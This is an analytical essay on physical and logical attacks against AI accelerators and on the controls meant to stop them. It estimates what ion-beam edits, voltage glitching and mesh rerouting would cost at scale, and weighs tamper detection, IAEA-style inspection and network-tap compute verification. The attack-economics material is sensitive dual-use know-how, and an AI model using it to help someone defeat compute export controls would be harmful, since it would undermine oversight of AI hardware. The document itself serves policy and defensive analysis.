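The current FIPS 140 standard, FIPS 140-3, has four security levels. A laboratory checks a product against a list of requirements for each level instead of scoring attacks. At Level 4, the highest, the product must have a tamper-detecting envelope around it and immediately erase its unprotected keys if the envelope is breached from any direction. It must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures, and against deliberately induced faults.

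A sealed server fits the description of an envelope on all sides much better than a mesh does, because a mesh leaves the back of the chip open. For a single-chip product, Level 4 mainly requires a hard, opaque coating that is likely to ruin the chip if removed, so a Level 4 chip need not have a mesh. A buyer learns from the certificate that the product responds to a breach, but not how many hours or dollars an attacker would need to get past the response.

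### When one success is enough

If finding an attack costs F and repeating it costs r per chip, attacking N chips costs

F + N × r.

A secret shared by all chips makes r almost zero. With F at $1 million, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $100 each, and unlocking a million would cost $1 each. A better mesh raises F, but even a tenfold increase leaves the cost of unlocking each chip trivial, as pay-TV operators learned in the 1990s.

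Under the European rules, repeating an attack earns no points if the first attack reveals a master key common to all chips. The rerouting attack in the table would then score 16, the bottom of the Basic band, instead of 29. Under the same rules, an attack that uses very expensive equipment should count as at least Moderate, so an evaluator might not leave the score at 16. The two rules are hard to reconcile here, but the first is the better guide to the economics.

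NVIDIA's identity keys differ from chip to chip, so extracting one doesn't reveal the keys of other chips. The public keys that check firmware or licences are the same on many chips, but they aren't secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading one. A shared key for decrypting firmware would be a more serious weakness, if a manufacturer used one.

Attackers can share knowledge as well as keys. Like the pay-TV pirates, an attacker could open a few chips with an ion beam to find a cheap attack on the rest, such as a voltage glitch that skips an instruction in the start-up code. ENISA puts a glitching workstation in its cheapest equipment category, below €10,000. If a technician paid $50 an hour could glitch one accelerator an hour, glitching 10,000 would cost $500,000 in wages. A mesh would not change that cost, so the voltage sensors and the start-up code have to be about as strong as the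 mesh.

How long an attack can take and still be worthwhile also depends on the key it extracts. ENISA's rules contrast a card whose individual key the issuer deactivates within days of a reported loss with a card that holds a system-wide key. An attack that takes a week is too slow to be useful against the first card, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile against the second. An accelerator that its owner attacks in private falls between these cases. Its key belongs to one chip, but nobody reports the chip lost, so the manufacturer has no reason to revoke the key.

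### Ten thousand accelerators, one at a time

Now suppose that every chip needs its own edit. The following estimate uses these assumptions:

- An ion-beam machine costs $3 million and the attacker writes it off in one year.
- It runs for 8,000 hours a year, with five operators who cost $150,000 each.
- An accelerator costs $30,000, and one that dies during the edit is a total loss.

Each machine with its crew then costs $3.75 million a year, or about $470 an hour. That is close to the $447 an hour that North Carolina State University charges companies for an instrument and an operator.

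Editing 10,000 chips at 7 hours each, the time Tarnovsky's company gave for the SLE66, takes 70,000 hours. Nine machines could finish in a year. The extra cost per accelerator that still works afterwards depends on the hours and on how many chips die:

| Hours per chip | Machines needed for 10,000 chips in a year | No chips lost | 1 in 10 lost | Half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | $3,300 | $7,000 | $37,000 |
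| 24 | 30 | $11,000 | $16,000 | $53,000 |
| 70 | 88 | $33,000 | $40,000 | $96,000 |

In April 2026 Ansari argued that physical attacks by states don't scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible" even for very capable attackers. The paper gives no cost estimate. If each chip took 7 hours and one in ten were destroyed, the attack would cost about $63 million for chips worth $300 million. A state that couldn't buy unrestricted accelerators might well pay that. Ansari's claim would become convincing if each chip took roughly 24 to 70 hours, or if about half the chips were destroyed.

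An accelerator, with its finer wires and many more layers, would probably take longer to attack than the SLE66. A smartcard only needs to work long enough for the attacker to extract its key, but a thief who wants to run the GPU afterwards needs it to work at a kilowatt for years, with its package and cooling restored. Removing the memory stacks or thinning the silicon could make that impossible. Nobody has published a survival rate for such an attack on an accelerator, and the table shows that this rate matters as much as the hours an attack takes.

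Other assumptions raise the estimated cost of an attack. If the machines last five years instead of one, the hourly rate falls to about $170. Operators also get faster with practice, and a chip that fails its edit may still be useful for spare parts or training.

Making an attack harder protects chips much more if the attacker has to repeat the extra work on each one. If random routing made the mesh take an extra year and $2 million to trace, that would add only $200 per chip for an attacker modifying 10,000 chips, because the attacker traces the layout once. A mesh that forces the attacker to make ten more connections on every chip adds machine time and breakages 10,000 times. Petrie's scattered off-switches rely on the same effect.

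### Smugglers, companies and states

Smugglers profit only if bypassing the protection costs less than the premium their buyers will pay. If a buyer who can't import accelerators legally pays an extra $15,000 each, a smuggler can profit from an edit that costs $7,000 per chip but not from one that costs $16,000. So the protection doesn't have to be very good to stop smugglers. But they also have easier options, such as falsifying paperwork or refusing to install optional location software, and a mesh becomes relevant to them only after those routes are closed.

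Smugglers may also hire help. Ansari describes a middle tier of well-funded groups in places with weak enforcement, who could use commercial tools to glitch a licence check or work out a key from power measurements. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each off-switch are enough to resist these attacks, because masking, glitch detectors and constant-time cryptography all take area. The glitch detectors matter most, since the off-switches hold no secret keys. Even if each off-switch needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors, so the extra area doesn't rule out the design.

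Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules are less likely to use an ion beam. In Ansari's account, their realistic attacks are mostly logical, such as loading modified firmware if the checks are weak, exploiting a flaw in the licence code, or disguising a workload. Editing 10,000 chips would also involve 45 operators, any of whom could tell a regulator. Against an ordinary company, signed firmware, audits and the threat of prosecution would probably be more effective than a mesh.

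State laboratories have the equipment and staff to attack secure hardware, and they don't risk prosecution at home. Petrie and Aarne say the public literature suggests that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states can probably do it. They find it hard to estimate the cost per device. Products from IBM and Private Machines have no publicly known breaks, though an older IBM device has one. The makers reveal little about how these products work, so the lack of a published break is weak evidence that they are secure. Petrie and Aarne also report rumours of more advanced American government projects, which outsiders cannot assess.

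The cost per device matters more than whether a state can break one. A state that spends $10 million to open a single enclosure learns something useful, but it can't run a large training programme on one GPU. It could if opening each further enclosure cost $1,000. No test in the public record would distinguish these two situations.

States can also add a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacturing, which no mesh can stop. Ansari considers this the more serious threat because one change can affect a whole production run. In the formula above, such a backdoor makes r almost zero again.

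### Detecting tampering or preventing it

Ansari concludes that physical protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and well-funded groups, and leaves evidence when a state attacks its own chips. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and look for signs that someone has diverted it. Inspectors of AI chips could check the chips they find against a registry, or cut open a sample and look for edits.

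Large-scale cheating is easier for inspectors to detect. If a state had edited 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one edited chip. If inspectors recognised only one in ten of the edited chips they checked, they would need to check about 300 chips for the same chance of catching one, which is still manageable. If they recognised one in a thousand, they would need to check about 30,000. The case for tamper evidence therefore depends on how visible a careful edit is, and nobody appears to have measured this on an accelerator.

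A mesh on its own is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a chip, because an attacker who successfully reroutes it does not set off the alarm. Seals and cameras continuously monitor the outside of the device. Petrie and Aarne point out that people have defeated some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of the accelerators in a data centre without being noticed. They also suggest that each accelerator regularly signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop.

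Inspectors also have to find the evidence in time to interrupt a training run. If inspections are randomly timed and always reveal the edits, a three-month run has a 22% chance of being interrupted when a site gets one inspection a year on average. With one inspection a month, the chance is 95%.

Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA comparison has limits. Nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect, and chips don't. The IAEA also works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't switch off a reactor. A state that expels the inspectors no longer cares whether it leaves evidence of tampering, and Petrie and Aarne's tamper-responsive enclosures are meant for that case.

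| Adversary | Would detecting tampering be enough? | What would prevention require? |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Rarely, since inspectors can't find the chip | A cost per chip above the smuggling premium |
| Company under regulation | Usually, with regular audits | Mostly signed firmware and sound licence code |
| State cheating in secret | Yes, if inspectors have access and can recognise an edit | A cost per chip that no public test has measured |
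| State cheating openly | No | The same, with a response that destroys the chip |

The last row requires the most resistance. The protection would have to hold on nearly every chip, against a laboratory with years to practise, and it would have to disable the accelerator before the attacker could prevent that. False alarms would then cause the losses described in the previous section. I don't think the published evidence for any mesh or enclosure comes close to showing that it could do this.

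### Verifying compute without trusting any chip

Another approach is to assume that all chip-level protection will fail against a state. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya designs a system for rivals such as the United States and China in which each side treats any chip it didn't make as untrusted, even after inspection.

The system watches the network cables instead of the processors:

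1. Simple devices called taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers.
2. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the data, and send only the signed hash to the other side.
3. The owner of the data centre stores the traffic itself.
4. Later, the other side picks some of the hashes at random and asks the owner to produce the matching data.
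5. Computers with no outside connection check that the data fits the hash, run the same work again and compare the results. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room.

Several processors from different supply chains do each calculation and check one another, so a backdoor in one of them isn't enough to defeat the system. An owner who switched off a tap would also have to forge plausible hashes, because the other side would notice if the hashes stopped. Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing data centres within weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

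The argument for accepting imperfect security is that each side wants to avoid being caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a secret training run were worth $1 billion to a state and exposure would cost it $20 billion, a detection chance above 5% would be enough to deter it. Deterring a state that valued the run more, or doubted that anyone would punish it, would take a higher chance.

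Cankaya also points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a memory error, so a cheater can always blame a malfunction. Meshes have the same problem. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips with one false alarm per million hours each would produce 876 false alarms a year. The parties would have to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate each case.

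The system still depends on physical security, but for the building instead of the chip. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, "if ever". Cameras, sensors or guards would therefore monitor who enters the data centre and what they touch, and inspectors would check the taps and cables. These checks have an advantage over looking for circuit edits because they don't require examining silicon at nanometre scale.

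This is a working draft that asks specialists to find its mistakes, and Cankaya describes its threat model as underdeveloped. No one has built the complete system, which also needs a data centre that both sides know about and an owner who lets the monitors in. A smuggled accelerator in an undeclared building has no tap on its cables, so any control meant to work there has to travel with the chip.
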